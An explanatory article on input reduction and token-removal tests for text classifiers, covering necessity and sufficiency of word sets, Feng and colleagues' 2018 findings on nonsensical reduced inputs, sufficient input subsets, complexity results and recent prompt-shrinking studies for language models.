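# Input Reduction and Token Removal as Tests of Which Words a Text Classifier Needs

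## What it means for a token to be necessary

Input reduction and token removal test which words in a text a classifier depends on. A text classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that reads a text and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hate speech or not for a post. To explain a single decision, researchers often score each word by how much it contributed and show the user the highest-scoring words. In a removal test, the experimenter checks these scores by removing words in order of score, running the classifier on the remaining text and seeing whether the label changes.

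### Classifiers, tokens and scores

A classifier takes a text x as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability f(y | x) for every label y. The prediction, c(x), is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence.

An attribution method gives each token a score for its contribution to one prediction, and sorting the tokens by score produces a ranking. Six methods come up again and again:

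- Leave-one-out (also known as occlusion) deletes one token at a time and records the fall in confidence, f(y | x) − f(y | x without token i).
- Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in a token's embedding, the vector of numbers that stands for the token inside the model.
- Integrated gradients add up those responses along a straight line from an all-zero embedding to the real one.
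- LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text, fits a linear regression to the results and uses each token's coefficient as its score.
- SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory: the average change in output when the token joins the others, taken over every order of joining.
- Attention scores are the weights with which a transformer model mixes information from its tokens, often just the weights in the final layer.

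Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, including how to define an absent feature. Someone with two conflicting rankings of the words in a review needs a check that doesn't assume either ranking is correct.

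### Faithful and plausible explanations

Asking people which ranking looks better is not an adequate check. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but every highlight would be false as an account of the model.

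Measurements also show this gap. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each label. On film reviews, attention scores matched the human marks best, with an agreement score of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. But removing the top-ranked tokens lowered confidence by 0.187 on average under LIME's ranking and by only 0.129 under attention's, so the ranking closer to human judgment was worse at identifying which tokens affected the output.

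Every test of an explanation's faithfulness is a proxy, because nobody can inspect a network's "real reasons" and compare them with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Token removal is a proxy that directly measures whether certain tokens are necessary or sufficient for a label, and both terms have exact meanings.

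### Necessary sets and sufficient sets

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two things that calling a word important can mean. A word is necessary if changing it will change the label, and sufficient if the label will stay the same as long as the word remains. The paper's example is a hate speech classifier given the sentence "I hate women". In a good classifier, "women" should be fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should have low sufficiency, because just mentioning women is not hate speech.

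To state this exactly one has to say what removal is. The replacement operator is whatever the experimenter does to a removed token: cutting it out, masking it, zeroing its embedding, blocking attention to it, or filling in another word. Let N be the set of all tokens in the text x, let S be some of them, and let K(S) be the text that results when the tokens in S stay and the operator acts on all the rest. For a given classifier, text and operator:

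- S is a sufficient set if c(K(S)) = c(x), so that the label survives with only S in place.
- S is a minimal sufficient set if it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is.
- S is a necessary set if c(K(N∖S)) ≠ c(x), so that taking S out of the full text changes the label.
- A token is necessary if it makes up a necessary set on its own.

The same experiment tests whether a set S is necessary and whether its complement is sufficient. K(N∖S) is the text with S removed, which leaves only the complement of S. S is necessary if the label of this text differs from the original, and the complement is sufficient if the label stays the same. A set is therefore necessary exactly when its complement is not sufficient. This holds for any classifier, provided the experimenter uses one operator throughout and the operator gives the same result each time.

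Whether a token counts as necessary may depend on the operator used to change it. A good classifier drops the hate label from "I hate women" when "oranges" replaces "women", but keeps it when "immigrants" does. Balkır and colleagues address this by defining necessity and sufficiency as proportions over many altered texts. Necessity is the share of texts in which changing the token changes the prediction, and sufficiency is the share in which changing other tokens leaves the prediction the same.

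A separate line of work on formal explanations considers all possible replacements. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) counts a set of features as sufficient only if every input that agrees with the original on those features gets the same label. It counts a set as contrastive if changing only those features can change the label. For a text of five tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, showing that one token is sufficient means covering 30,000⁴ texts, about 8 × 10¹⁷, whereas the removal test runs one. A label that survives removal is thus weak evidence of formal sufficiency. But if the operator fills in ordinary words, a single flip proves the replaced set contrastive, because the definition requires only one example.

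Every word in a minimal sufficient set is needed to keep that set sufficient, but the text may contain a different sufficient set with fewer words. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) pose the harder problem for necessity, finding the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the label. An exact answer requires trying every combination of words, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to find approximate answers.

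With real classifiers, adding tokens to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. Suppose a classifier labels "never dull, always great" positive. It may well give "great" alone the same label, but label "dull great" negative because "never" is missing. Then "never" and "always" together form a necessary set, since removing them changes the label. The larger set "never", "dull" and "always" is not necessary, because removing all three leaves "great", which is labeled positive.

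### Two classifiers and one sentence

Consider the text "a great and superb film" and two simple classifiers. The either-word classifier outputs "positive" if the text contains "great" or "superb", and "negative" otherwise. The both-words classifier outputs "positive" only if the text contains both. The removal operator is plain deletion.

| Text left after deletion | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier |
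|---|---|---|
| a great and superb film | positive | positive |
| a and superb film | positive | negative |
| a great and film | positive | negative |
| a and film | negative | negative |
| great | positive | negative |
| superb | positive | negative |
| great superb | positive | positive |

For the either-word classifier, each adjective is sufficient by itself and neither is necessary, because the label stays positive when only "great" or only "superb" is deleted. The pair is jointly necessary, since deleting both turns the label negative. For the both-words classifier, each adjective is necessary, neither is sufficient by itself, and the only minimal sufficient set is the pair.

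Attribution scores can blur or erase this difference. Suppose both classifiers give "positive" a probability of 0.9 when their condition holds and 0.2 when it doesn't. Leave-one-out on the either-word classifier gives "great" a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same as "film", so a reader of the scores would conclude that no word in the review mattered. On the both-words classifier, each adjective scores 0.7. Shapley values avoid the zero scores for the adjectives, but they are identical for the two classifiers. Under the either-word rule, an adjective contributes 0.7 if it is added before the other one and nothing if it is added after. The both-words rule reverses these contributions, so each adjective averages 0.35 under either rule.

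Redundancy, which is common in ordinary prose, makes it hard to say which individual tokens are necessary. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one adjective cannot change the prediction. Ranking tokens by a single number works best if each token contributes independently, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify this independence as an assumption behind using heat maps as explanations. In this review, however, the contribution of "great" depends on whether "superb" is present.

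Sets of tokens describe what a classifier needs better than single scores do. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) collect small, non-overlapping sufficient sets until the remaining tokens no longer support the decision. They show that their procedure returns several separate sets when a model combines its evidence like a logical "or", and one merged set when it combines evidence like a logical "and". For the film review, it would return "great" and "superb" as two sets for the either-word classifier and as one set for the both-words classifier. Because the procedure stops only when the remaining tokens no longer support the decision, the whole collection is a necessary set under their operator, which replaces each missing feature with an average value.

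This pattern follows from a general duality that *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets out between minimal sufficient sets and minimal contrastive sets. Each minimal set of one kind shares at least one token with every minimal set of the other kind, and would stop doing so if any of its tokens were removed. Breaking the either-word classifier's decision requires replacing both "great" and "superb", so the minimal contrastive set is the pair. Replacing either word is enough to break the both-words classifier's decision. With a single replacement operator, the duality is safe to rely on only if keeping more tokens never loses the label, which is true of these two classifiers but not of the one that failed on "dull great".

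### Two families of test

An experimenter can remove tokens from the bottom or the top of a ranking. Removing low-ranked tokens tests whether the remaining tokens are sufficient. If the ranking is good, the label should stay the same until few tokens are left. Removing top-ranked tokens tests whether they are jointly necessary, and with a good ranking the label should change early.

Even with a perfect ranking, the results in both families depend on how the classifier combines words. For "a great and superb film", such a ranking puts the two adjectives at the top. With the either-word classifier, removal from the bottom can continue until one word is left, but removal from the top takes two deletions to flip the label. With the both-words classifier, removal from the bottom has to stop at two words, and one deletion from the top flips the label. A late flip may therefore reflect redundancy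 in the text rather than a fault in the ranking.

Input reduction, in the strict sense, is a sufficiency test. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, which repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the prediction stays the same. The words left at the end, the remainder, are sufficient by construction, but the procedure doesn't show that they are necessary. With leave-one-out scores on the either-word classifier, all five tokens start at zero. Breaking ties from the left removes "a" and then "great". The positive label now depends on "superb" alone, so its score rises to 0.7, "and" and "film" are removed next, and the remainder is "superb". Yet "superb" is not necessary, because deleting it from the original review leaves "a great and film", which is still classified as positive.

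The run shows that the four removed tokens are not a necessary set. This follows from the rule about complements, because "superb" is sufficient and the classifier can therefore do without all four at once, including "great". To learn whether a remainder is necessary, the experimenter has to remove it from the full text and run the classifier on everything else. This token removal test takes one extra run.

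Necessity tests have the opposite limit, since they don't show whether a word is sufficient. If deleting "women" from "I hate women" flips the label, the word is necessary under deletion, but "women" alone may or may not trigger the hate label. Whether it does may be the more pressing question for someone auditing a classifier for bias against the groups it is meant to protect.

Both families also have graded versions, which measure changes in confidence instead of whether the label flips. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and higher scores are considered better. The sufficiency score is the drop when only the top-ranked tokens are kept, so lower is better. Balkır and colleagues note that "comprehensiveness" is often used in papers to mean necessity, but the two are related, not identical. If confidence in a two-label task falls from 0.95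 to 0.60, comprehensiveness is a substantial 0.35, but the label stays the same, so the removed tokens are not a necessary set.

### Where the tests came from

The idea began with images. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, scored the pixels of handwritten digits and then inverted them in order of score. Support for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and very slowly when they started with pixels scored near zero. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended pixel flipping to patches of colour photographs, which they overwrote with random values, and summarised the decline as an area. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers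 in NLP*, applied the test to text. They "deleted" words from newsgroup posts by setting the word vectors to zero, and found that accuracy fell on posts the classifier had got right and rose on posts it had got wrong. Later that year, Li and colleagues generalised deletion to erasing any part of a model's representation, from single vector dimensions to whole words. In 2018, Feng and colleagues introduced input reduction, which removes the least important words first. The ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues made comprehensiveness and sufficiency a standard pair a year later, and Zhou and Shah described them in 2022 as by far the most widely used measures of their kind.

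## Reducing an input to the few words that keep the prediction

Feng and colleagues devised input reduction as a complement to heat maps, which highlight words with high scores. They wanted to see how a model behaves when the low-scoring words are removed. If the scores are right, the remaining words should be ones that a reader would also call important. In their experiments, the remaining text was often one or two words that made no sense to people.

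### The algorithm

The classifier first reads the full text x and predicts a label y. From then on y stays fixed, and the correct answer plays no part. The importance of token xᵢ is its leave-one-out score,

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

where x₋ᵢ is the text without token i. The score is negative when deleting the token raises the confidence. The reduction then runs as a loop:

1. Compute g for every token in the current text.
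2. Delete the token with the lowest g.
3. Run the classifier on the shorter text. If it still predicts y, go back to step 1 with the shorter text.
4. If the prediction has changed, put the last token back and stop. The text at that point is the remainder.

Going back to step 1 after each deletion matters because the scores change as words are removed. In one published reduction of the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" has the highest score of the remaining words after one deletion and the lowest after a second. A ranking fixed after the first deletion would have kept "advertisement" to the end.

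Leave-one-out is slow because each pass through the loop needs one run per remaining word. A text of 20 words can take 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs. Feng and colleagues therefore estimated the scores from gradients. For each word, they took the dot product of its embedding eᵢ and the gradient of f(y | x) with respect to that embedding. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, in which a small change δ in eᵢ changes the output by about δ · ∇f. Setting the embedding to zero means δ = −eᵢ, so confidence should fall by about eᵢ · ∇f. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every word. The formula estimates the effect of zeroing a word's embedding, while the algorithm removes the word, but Feng and colleagues report that the approximation picked the same words as the exhaustive search. They used it in all their experiments.

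Always deleting the least important word can produce a text where any further deletion changes the label, even though a different early deletion would have allowed a shorter text. To find the shortest texts they could, Feng and colleagues added beam search, which follows several reductions in parallel and may delete any of the k least important words at each step. For a text of L words, the width is max(1, min(k, L − 3)). They set k to five, so the search considers five deletions while eight or more words remain, then four, three and two as the text shrinks, and only one when four or fewer words remain. Wider beams gave comparable results.

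### One question, step by step

In their three main tasks, Feng and colleagues shortened a question or hypothesis and left the accompanying paragraph, premise or image whole. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model marks the span of a paragraph that answers a question. In SNLI, it decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They chose paired tasks because a reader can see at once that a one-word question is too short to answer. They report similar results for sentiment analysis and a quiz game, where the text is the only input.

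The fullest example uses a paragraph about two American football teams preparing for the Super Bowl. The Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model predicts the first and last words of the answer separately, so each reduction step has two confidence scores. The model's answer is "Stanford University" at every step.

| Question | Start | End | Deleted next |
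|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

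The first word removed is "Broncos", the only one that tells the two teams apart. Without it, no person could say which practice site the question is about, yet the start confidence goes up slightly. Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as high throughout, which is true until the last deletion, "Where", more than halves the start confidence. The algorithm still makes this deletion because the model picks the same span.

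### The results of 2018

With beam search, the reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

To test whether these fragments still carried enough information for a person, the researchers drew 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. In a second experiment, workers saw the original next to two fragments of equal length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and said which fragment they preferred.

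| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, word overlap with the right answer) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

The models gave the same answers to the reduced inputs as to the originals, so they were right on all of these examples. People were far less accurate on the reduced inputs from SQuAD, VQA and the entailment class of SNLI. Their accuracy on SNLI's neutral class hardly changed, and on contradiction it stayed well above the one in three expected from guessing. Workers who tend to answer "neutral" or "contradiction" when shown a fragment would produce this pattern, so the drop on entailment shouldn't be taken to represent all of SNLI. The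 unweighted average of human accuracy across the three classes fell from about 69% to 47%.

Feng and colleagues call the choice between reduced and random fragments almost fifty-fifty, which describes four of the five rows fairly well. On VQA, however, workers chose the reduced question 61.60% of the time. The standard error for 200 independent choices would be about 3.5 points, so the algorithm probably did keep something in the VQA questions that people recognized as useful.

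Feng and colleagues also tested whether the fragments transfer to a second model. They took 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each class, made with a network called BiMPM, and ran them through the Decomposable Attention Model, which has a different architecture. It gave the same prediction for 122 of the 150 inputs (81.3%), so the fragments' effect is not specific to one set of weights. The researchers attributed the nonsensical fragments mainly to overconfidence, and fine-tuning the models to make low-confidence predictions on reduced inputs left longer fragments. All three networks whose inputs they reduced used LSTMs, a recurrent design that transformers have since largely replaced, so the averages above describe that generation of models.

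### What the stopping rule guarantees

The remaining words are sufficient by construction, but only together with whatever the experimenter held fixed. "Did" is sufficient for the Tesla answer when the paragraph is also in the input. If the model already gave that answer from the paragraph and an empty question, any word would have passed. Running the model once more with the question left blank would show whether it did.

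The length of the remainder depends on more than the classifier. With two labels and the plain version of the algorithm (exact leave-one-out scores and no beam), deleting any single word of the remainder changes the prediction. Deleting the word with the lowest g leaves the highest confidence in y, so if that deletion lowers the confidence below one half, every other deletion does too.

The argument fails with three labels. Suppose deleting word A leaves the original label at 0.45 and another at 0.50, while deleting word B leaves the original at 0.40 and the other two at 0.35 and 0.25. Word A has the lower importance, so the algorithm tries deleting it first and stops because the label changes, even though deleting B would have kept the label. Gradient estimates weaken the guarantee further, because the word with the lowest estimated importance may not have the lowest true importance.

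Even when no single word can go, a larger deletion may still succeed. Consider a two-label sentiment classifier, the text "not bad great", and these made-up probabilities of "positive":

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not bad great | 0.90 |
| bad great | 0.45 |
| not bad | 0.40 |
| not great | 0.10 |
| great | 0.95 |
| not | 0.30 |
| bad | 0.05 |

Deleting any one of the three words turns the label negative, so input reduction stops immediately and returns all three, even though "great" alone is enough to keep the prediction. To reach "great", the method would first have to reduce the input to "bad great", which the stopping rule forbids.

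An input can also have more than one remainder. For the either-word classifier, breaking ties from the right instead of the left changes the remainder from "superb" to "great". The same happens with real models. Feng and colleagues note that beam search often produced several remainders of the same minimum length for one input. A single published remainder is therefore one of several possible answers, and the choice may depend on how the code sorts equal scores.

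The remaining words may also be unnecessary in the full text, as the "superb" example showed. The Broncos reduction doesn't test the effect of removing "did practice Super" from the original question, which would leave "Where the Broncos for the Bowl". The model might well still answer "Stanford University".

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues search for sets of features that are enough on their own to give a confidence of at least τ, a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.85 for beer reviews and 0.7 for handwritten digits. The search has two passes. The first, backward selection, repeatedly masks the feature whose loss leaves the highest confidence. It continues until every feature is masked, even if the confidence falls below τ along the way. The second pass restores features one at a time, starting with the last one masked, and stops as soon as the confidence reaches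 τ. The restored features form a sufficient input subset. Both passes then run again on the rest of the input.

With τ at 0.5 and the probabilities above, backward selection on "not bad great" first removes "not", which leaves a probability of 0.45, then "bad", which raises it to 0.95, and finally "great". The second pass restores "great", which brings the probability back to 0.95, and stops with that one word. Input reduction kept all three words.

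The procedure guarantees that dropping any single feature from a subset it returns would push the confidence below τ. Otherwise, the first pass would have found a deletion that kept the confidence at τ or above, and the second pass would have stopped earlier, at the smaller set. The procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest subset overall. If we swap two of the made-up numbers, so that "not bad" scores 0.45 and "bad great" 0.40, backward selection removes "great" first, and the second pass then has to restore all three words.

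Carter and colleagues tested their order of removal on an LSTM that predicts how highly a beer reviewer rated the aroma, comparing it with orders from integrated gradients, LIME and leave-one-out scores computed once on the full text. With the same number of words, the selections from the other three methods often fell far short of the threshold, and those methods needed significantly more words to reach it. All the methods used the same second pass when they had to reach the threshold, so the difference in the number of words comes from the order. This supports recomputing the scores after every removal, though the comparison favors backward selection, which optimizes the quantity that the test measures. Finding one subset of a 100-word review by backward selection takes about 5,000 model runs, and that number grows with the square of the review's length.

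They also tried their subsets on a second model and got a different result from Feng and colleagues. Subsets from the LSTM were typically insufficient for a convolutional network that performed about as well on the same reviews, and vice versa. The two findings are compatible because an SNLI fragment only has to make one of three labels score highest, with the full premise still available, whereas a beer-review subset has to reach a high confidence with everything else masked. The two models had learned to use different evidence. The convolutional network's subsets included all-purpose praise such as "very nice" and "delicious", while the LSTM relied more on combinations of words about aroma.

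### Why the smallest set is hard to find

A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, about a million for 20 tokens and a billion for 30. Complexity theory gives strong reason to think that no algorithm can avoid trying them all for every neural network.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set of features for models with yes-or-no inputs. They count a set as sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. For a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, finding the smallest set takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the input. Each feature contributes a fixed amount, so one can sort the contributions and keep the largest. For free binary decision diagrams,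 which generalize decision trees, the problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known and most researchers believe that none exists.

For multilayer networks, finding a small set of words that guarantees the prediction belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that complexity theorists expect to be harder than NP. One has to choose a set and then confirm that no way of filling in the other words would change the output. Even checking one proposed set is intractable in the worst case.

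Input reduction fixes what happens to the missing words, so one run of the classifier can check whether a set of words keeps the prediction, without testing other replacements. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that finding the smallest set that keeps a network's label is still NP-complete when a fixed baseline value, such as a mask token, replaces every missing feature. Approximating the smallest set is also hard. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the number of features. Keeping the entire text is already within a factor of n, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can guarantee little improvement over not reducing the text at all.

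These theorems cover the worst case over all networks of a certain type, and they assume inputs of fixed length, so they don't quite apply to plain deletion. They also don't rule out finding an exact answer when the smallest set is tiny. Testing every single word and every pair of words in a text of n words takes n(n + 1)/2 runs, the same number as a complete reduction with leave-one-out scores. For a 20-word question, 210 runs are enough to determine whether any one or two words keep the prediction on their own. When reduced inputs are as short on average as those in 2018, the exhaustive check would often be a better use of computing time.

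### Choices that change the remainder

Two programs described as input reduction can return different remainders for the same model and text, partly because they rank words differently. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text classifiers, ranks the words once, by deleting each in turn from the initial text, and then tries deletions in that order. On "a great and superb film", a fixed left-to-right order that stops at the first label change deletes "a", "great" and "and", then stops because deleting "superb" would change the label. This leaves "superb film". If the words are scored again after each deletion, "superb" eventually ranks as the most important, so "film" is deleted too. TextAttack's recipe also has no beam search, while *input reduction* in AllenNLP, another library, has a default beam width of three instead of five.

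If a program doesn't allow stopwords (very common words such as "the", "did" and "where") to be deleted, they will remain in every reduced input, and a result like "did" will reflect the program more than the model. TextAttack's input reduction recipe lists a constraint against modifying stopwords, but the constraint may not apply, because its code marks it as compatible only with word swaps and the recipe deletes words. Running the recipe on a sentence with several stopwords to see whether they disappear is safer than relying on the listing. This matters most for sentiment, because common stopword lists include "not".

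Some tasks require protecting certain words from removal. Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019), in *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, applied input reduction to BERT, an early transformer model, on a task where the classifier judges the sentiment toward one named thing in a sentence, such as the dumplings in "I love their dumplings". They never removed the words naming the target, because the question of sentiment toward it would lose its meaning without them. Using exact leave-one-out scores, they found that most of the remainders in their case study could be interpreted sensibly, and they used the remainders to look for causes of misclassifications. These few examples can't show how common sensible remainders are, but they do show that input reduction doesn't always produce nonsense. When a word is protected, the test can only show that the other remaining words are sufficient together with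 it.

The experimenter also has to decide which label to preserve. Feng and colleagues preserve the predicted label, even when it is wrong. TextAttack compares the output with the correct label and skips every text the model misclassifies, so it can't be used for the kind of error analysis Rietzler and colleagues had in mind.

A larger decision is whether to preserve the label or the confidence. The label is what a user of the classifier sees, and preserving it requires no arbitrary threshold. But with three labels, a prediction can survive at a confidence just above one third, where the remaining words support it only weakly. Confidence also fell in the last step of the Broncos path. Requiring both confidences to stay above 0.85 would have ended that reduction at "Where did practice Super ?". In one SNLI example, the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrinks to "dancing", and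 the confidence in "contradiction" falls from 0.977 to 0.706. This reduction satisfies the label rule but not the threshold that Carter and colleagues used for beer reviews. A threshold leaves more words and ensures that they support the label more strongly, but someone has to choose and report it. It would not have kept "Broncos" in the question, because removing that word left the confidence high.

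### Shrinking prompts for large language models

In 2026 several groups applied the same idea to prompts, the texts that people write to instruct large language models. They did this partly because every token of a prompt takes money and computing time. A language model's answer is free text and can vary between runs, so each group had to define what counted as "the same prediction".

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) uses delta debugging, a software-testing technique for shrinking an input that makes a program fail. The technique splits the text into parts and tests whether any part alone preserves the behavior. If none does, it tests whether removing one part preserves it. If that fails too, it splits the text into smaller parts and repeats the tests. It stops when removing any single remaining unit would change the behavior. The technique doesn't use an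 attribution method to rank the units, so it finds a sufficient set without testing an explanation.

One study used a prompt containing a 1,749-character worked example that shows a model how to turn programming instructions into logical expressions. A shortened version counted as preserving the output only if the model produced the same logical expressions as before on two test inquiries, in both the original run and a repeat. Six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each tested at two randomness settings, gave twelve reductions. These removed 65.3% of the characters on average, ranging from 38.4% to 87.3%. Identifiers and constraints tended to remain, while notes on how one instruction related to the previous one were mostly removed.

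Larger models generally tolerated more deletion, but model family also mattered. On average, 68% of the example was deleted for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 52% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. These percentages come from one worked example and two inquiries, so they do not describe prompts in general.

Alfageeh and colleagues call the surviving content causally necessary, but the procedure shows only that the shortened prompt fails if it loses any one of the remaining units. The full prompt might still work without that unit, for the same reason that "superb" was dispensable in the film review. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, only four of the six models reproduced their original output in all ten further runs of their own shortened prompt. When the researchers gave each shortened prompt to the five other models, 22 of the 30 pairings produced output in a valid form, and only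 eight matched the full prompt's output completely. The shortest prompts tended to transfer worst, which suggests that heavy reduction leaves cues specific to the model used to guide it.

*Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser criterion than an unchanged label. Language models rewrote 60 machine-written prompts, averaging 128 words, to make them shorter. The study compared three methods: direct instruction, an evolutionary search over candidates, and reinforcement learning. The score gave equal weight to brevity and to BERTScore, which measured how similar in meaning the answers to the original and shortened prompts were. The prompts shrank to between 4% and 25% of their original length, with BERTScores of 0.88 to 0.90. Because the score adds the two terms, a large gain in brevity can offset some loss of fidelity, which a rule requiring the same label would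 not allow. A BERTScore of 0.89 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers from two runs of the original prompt would be. Since the short prompts are rewritten, they may also contain words that the originals lack. The results therefore show that a short prompt can elicit a similar answer, but not which words of the original the model used.

*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the test closest to checking a classifier's label. A skill is a packaged set of instructions that an AI agent loads when a task needs it, and the agent picks a skill by reading short descriptions. *SkillReducer* splits each description into clauses and applies delta debugging. A set of clauses passes only if, for every test query, a routing model picks the right skill from a pool that also contains four similar skills and one written to be confused with it. The output is one choice from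 a short list, as in classification, but it has to hold for several queries at once, whereas Feng and colleagues required only that the prediction hold for one paragraph, premise or image.

Across 600 skills, descriptions shrank by 48% on average, which includes some rewording of the clauses that were kept. Gao and colleagues expected the simulated choice to allow too many deletions, so they installed each shortened description in a real coding agent and ran the queries again. If the agent no longer picked the skill, they restored up to three deleted clauses, one at a time, and returned to the original description if that failed.

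## Why the remaining words are often nonsense

Input reduction can shrink a question about Tesla's spending to "did" while the model gives the same answer with more confidence. The remaining word alone doesn't show why, and several causes can be present at once. The model may be overconfident on text unlike anything in its training data. The importance ranking of the words may have shifted during the reduction, so that the algorithm removed words that once scored high. The dataset may contain patterns that let a model predict the answer from words no person would rely on, or the procedure may find odd fragments because it searches for them. The explanation may also be sound, and readers may be wrong to expect a model's evidence to look like their own.

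### Overconfidence on fragments

Standard training increases the probability a classifier gives to the correct label, and every training text has a correct label. The model is therefore never trained to spread its probability evenly when a text supports no label. Feng and colleagues compare the remaining words to "rubbish examples", a term from image recognition for inputs that belong to no class but still get a confident prediction. The usual example is pure noise, which is far from any training image. A question with one word missing is very close to a real question, which makes the confident answer more worrying.

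To test this explanation, they trained the missing uncertainty into the models. They ran input reduction on every training example, collected all the shortest versions in a set X̃, and fine-tuned each model to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)),

where the first sum runs over the ordinary training examples and the second over the fragments x̃ in X̃. H is the entropy of the output, −Σ p log p over the labels. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same share. The first term preserves accuracy on normal text, the second pushes the model toward "don't know" on fragments, and λ sets the balance (0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI, 0.0001 for VQA).

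| Task | Words in the remainder, before and after | Accuracy on full inputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 → 4.97 | 77.41 → 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 → 2.20 | 85.71 → 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 → 2.87 | 61.61 → 61.54 |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence was 0.52 instead of 0.91. Human accuracy on the reduced questions rose from 31.72% to 51.61% for SQuAD and from 40.60% to 51.85% for VQA. The changes on SNLI were small, with accuracy rising about five points for entailment and three for contradiction but falling two for neutral.

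Part of this gain may come from length alone, since longer fragments are easier for people whatever words they contain. Comparing the reduced inputs with random fragments of equal length controls for this. After fine-tuning, workers preferred the reduced SQuAD questions to the random fragments 62.75% of the time, up from 53.70%, and preferences in the three SNLI classes rose by seven or eight points. On VQA the preference barely changed (61.60% to 61.88%), so the added length may explain most of the improvement there.

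Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths, which improved neither accuracy nor the length of the remainders. The models fine-tuned on inputs shortened by input reduction had therefore learned something more specific than to be unsure about short text. Overfitting can also cause overconfidence, because late in training a network can lower its loss by making its probabilities more extreme without getting more answers right. But input reduction gave similar results on checkpoints of the SQuAD model from every training epoch, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

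The fine-tuning experiment shows that training can remove the behavior, but not what caused it. Even if "did" had carried a real statistical hint about the answer, the entropy term would have penalized the model for using it, and the reduced inputs would still have grown longer.

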